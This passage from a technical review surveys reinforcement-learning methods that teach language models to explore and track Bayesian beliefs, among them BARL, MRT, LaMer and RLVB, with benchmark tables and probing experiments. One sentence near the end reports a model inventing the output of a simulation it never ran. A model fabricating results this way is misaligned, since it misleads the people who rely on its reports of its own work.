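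The product for the true answer is always 1, because the rewards are calculated from that answer. BARL can therefore compute this posterior only in training. At test time, the model receives no rewards and must choose its next step directly from the text, as in policy inference.

This also limits where a theorem in the paper applies. In a tree with $2^d$ equally likely places for a reward, a policy that depends only on the current position finds the reward with probability $1/2^d$, while one that eliminates each failed place always finds it. Elimination requires feedback after each attempt, and a model working on a mathematics problem by itself gets none. *ECHO* (2026) applies the same kind of argument to agents that receive outside evidence at every turn, which fits the theorem's assumptions better.

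In the paper's toy example, the model writes a sequence of 0s, 1s and 2s and has to repeat the symbol in its prompt three times in a row within 29 steps, which is just long enough to include all 27 possible triplets. The prompt is 0 or 1 in training and 2 in testing. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning memorised 000 and 111 and failed on the new prompt. BARL rewarded the model for trying candidate triplets it hadn't yet tried, and the model learned to keep trying new ones. It learned faster when the candidates were only 000, 111 and 222. But that set includes the test solution, so training had already rewarded the model for writing 222. The example therefore shows the benefit of a good prior more than an ability to find solutions outside it.

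Zhang and colleagues then trained three models on mathematics problems. The table gives their average percent accuracy on four benchmarks. GRPO samples several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The "progress" method adds the progress reward for the true answer but doesn't use other candidates.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Progress | BARL |
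|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

The comparison with "progress" best measures what the posterior adds, and the difference is only 0.6 or 0.7 points. The savings in computation were larger, with BARL needing up to 39% fewer tokens than the progress method and up to 50% fewer than GRPO.

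Another test supports the argument that ordinary training doesn't require exploration. A model limited to 32 tokens per response reached about the same training accuracy as one allowed 1,024, but did poorly on new problems. The untrained model wrote phrases such as "let's reconsider" more often than the BARL model but was less accurate, so more reflection in the text isn't a sign of better exploration.

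### Learning to explore from results

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats a long stretch of reasoning as a series of episodes in the same task, much as RL² does. A new episode starts where the model changes direction, for example with the word "Wait". After any episode, a program can cut the reasoning short and make the model answer. Let $J_j$ be the probability that this answer is correct after $j$ episodes, and $J^*_j$ the best achievable probability. The goal is to keep the cumulative regret $\sum_j (J^*_j - J_j)$ low.

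A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters often failed to do this. In responses with 6 to 10 episodes, accuracy rose with each episode. In responses with 41 to 45 episodes, accuracy stopped rising and sometimes fell. A majority vote among several answers given after fewer episodes was more accurate.

Since $J^*_j$ is unknown, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT) instead adds a bonus for progress, $\alpha(J_{j+1} - J_j)$, to the reward for the final answer. MRT uses no set of candidate tasks and no posterior. On five mathematics benchmarks, MRT raised one small model's average accuracy from 54.5% to 55.9%, while GRPO raised it to 55.0%. A second model started at 44.9% and reached 47.1% with MRT and 46.0% with GRPO. MRT's gains were two to three times those of GRPO, as Qu and colleagues report, but both methods' gains are small. GRPO also needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as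 MRT to reach the same accuracy. A direct penalty on length lowered the first model's accuracy to 50.8%.

*SHAPE* (2026) criticises the bonus, which it writes as $\alpha(R - J_j)$, where $R$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and $J_j$ is the chance of success at point $j$. A successful response earns a bonus of $0.8\alpha$ at a point where that chance was 0.2, but only $0.2\alpha$ where it was 0.8. This can reward a model for taking a detour and recovering. If training instead added up the changes in the chance of success over all episodes, the loss from the detour would cancel the gain from the recovery.

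Agents that act in an environment are closer to the original meta-RL problem, because they get real observations. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) gives an agent up to three attempts at the same task, each from the same starting point. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next attempt. Training adds the returns of later attempts, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt, to the return of the current one. As in RL², this rewards early exploration that improves later attempts. Training also scores each reflection by the reward from the next attempt.

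The table compares this method, LaMer, with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that trains on independent attempts. Both used the same 4-billion-parameter model and the same number of attempts per update. Success rates are in percent.

| Environment | GiGPO, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
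| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt and much better by the third, as one would expect from an agent that explores first. GiGPO would therefore be the better choice on those tasks for a user who needs the first attempt to succeed. LaMer also had an advantage in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which the agent can see the whole board. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' claim that history can help even in a fully visible problem. LaMer also did better on two kinds of household task that it hadn't trained on (81.0% against 58.1%, and 50.2% against 36.0%), but training took about twice as long.

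The agent did better when it kept only its reflections than when it also kept the full record of earlier attempts, with success rates of 80.5% and 74.4% on MineSweeper. An ideal agent would never do worse with more of the history, so this result probably reflects how poorly a small model uses a long text.

Several groups extended this approach in 2026. *MAGE* (2026) rewards only the final episode, so the agent can use earlier ones to explore, and also trains agents in games against other agents. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains on many tasks without reflection or an external memory, to isolate the effect of training across episodes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies the approach, with reflection, to agents that search for information.

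### An exact posterior that teaches when to stop

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reintroduces the posterior in tasks where a simulator can compute it exactly. In one task, an object is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the object, so it must be under cup 2 or 4. A reward for the final answer would reinforce a lucky guess of cup 4. The paper's method, RLVB, instead scores each action by its log probability under a teacher that plans ahead with the exact posterior. Lifting another cup scores about 0, and naming cup 4 scores −7.42, whether or not the object is there.

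This teacher doesn't know the answer, unlike the informed policies that DPT imitates. In the two-door example, such a teacher would read the sign first.

Sin and colleagues trained three models that can read images and tested them on three benchmarks, two of which were not used in training. RLVB raised accuracy by 17.1 points on average. Rewarding only the final answer lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO.

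The gain came mostly from learning to act on uncertainty, not from better inference. Before each action, the model wrote down which answers it still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and this list still had several answers, untrained models gave a final answer anyway on 3 to 68% of such turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After RLVB, they did so on 0.1 to 2.2%. The lists were not consistently more accurate than before. When Sin and colleagues rewarded one model only for the accuracy of its list, its success rate didn't improve on any benchmark, and fell on two. The HyperX cheetah had a similar problem, failing even when it was given the exact belief.

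### What carries over from the theory

BARL takes its prior from the probabilities the model gives to its own answers, and nobody has checked whether these are accurate. MRT and LaMer have no explicit prior, but the choice of training problems acts as one, as it does in RL². RLVB uses the simulator's true prior.

The theory fits agents that gather evidence better than it fits pure reasoning. Bayes' rule changes a belief only when an observation arrives, and it assumes that the reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it has seen, so an ideal reasoner would know the answer to a mathematics problem as soon as it had read the problem. A language model's reasoning is computation and adds no new observations. If the model reasons its way to a wrong answer, the factor $q_t(y_i)$ in BARL's weights still rises, much as an agent can mistake its own actions for evidence. BARL's other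 factor corrects this only when the true answer is available.

None of these methods makes a model calculate a posterior at test time, though a model may have learned to track one. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, show how one could find out. A model recommends one of three flights, sees which one the user prefers, and repeats this for five rounds. One copy of the model learned to imitate an exact Bayesian assistant, and another learned from the users' true choices. The first agreed with the assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. (Some of this gap may be inevitable, because the flight with the highest expected value isn't always the one the user is most likely to choose.)

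Simple probes could read beliefs about the user from both copies, more accurately from the first. To test whether the copies used these beliefs, the researchers replaced part of each copy's internal state with one that represented a different belief, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and only then. The copy trained on the Bayesian assistant scored 77% and the other 52%, close to chance. The edit had to cover several layers and many tokens to have any effect. In the upper layers, the probes could still read the belief, but changing it no longer affected the recommendation. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe finds.

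Asking a model for its probabilities is easier but less reliable. In one test in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a model without reasoning ranked the right hypothesis first but got the probabilities wrong. With reasoning, it gave the exact posterior. On a harder problem, another model made up the output of a simulation it had not run, and got the posterior right only when it could run code. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that belief updates read from a model's internal state are closer to Bayes' rule in early rounds than the ones it states, but the updates get worse as the interaction goes on.

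If the possible tasks can be listed, a designer can avoid the question by keeping the posterior outside the model. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) does this with an ordinary program that updates the probability of each task and passes the results to the language model, which chooses the action. An operator can read the exact belief behind every decision, but someone must first list the tasks and their initial probabilities.
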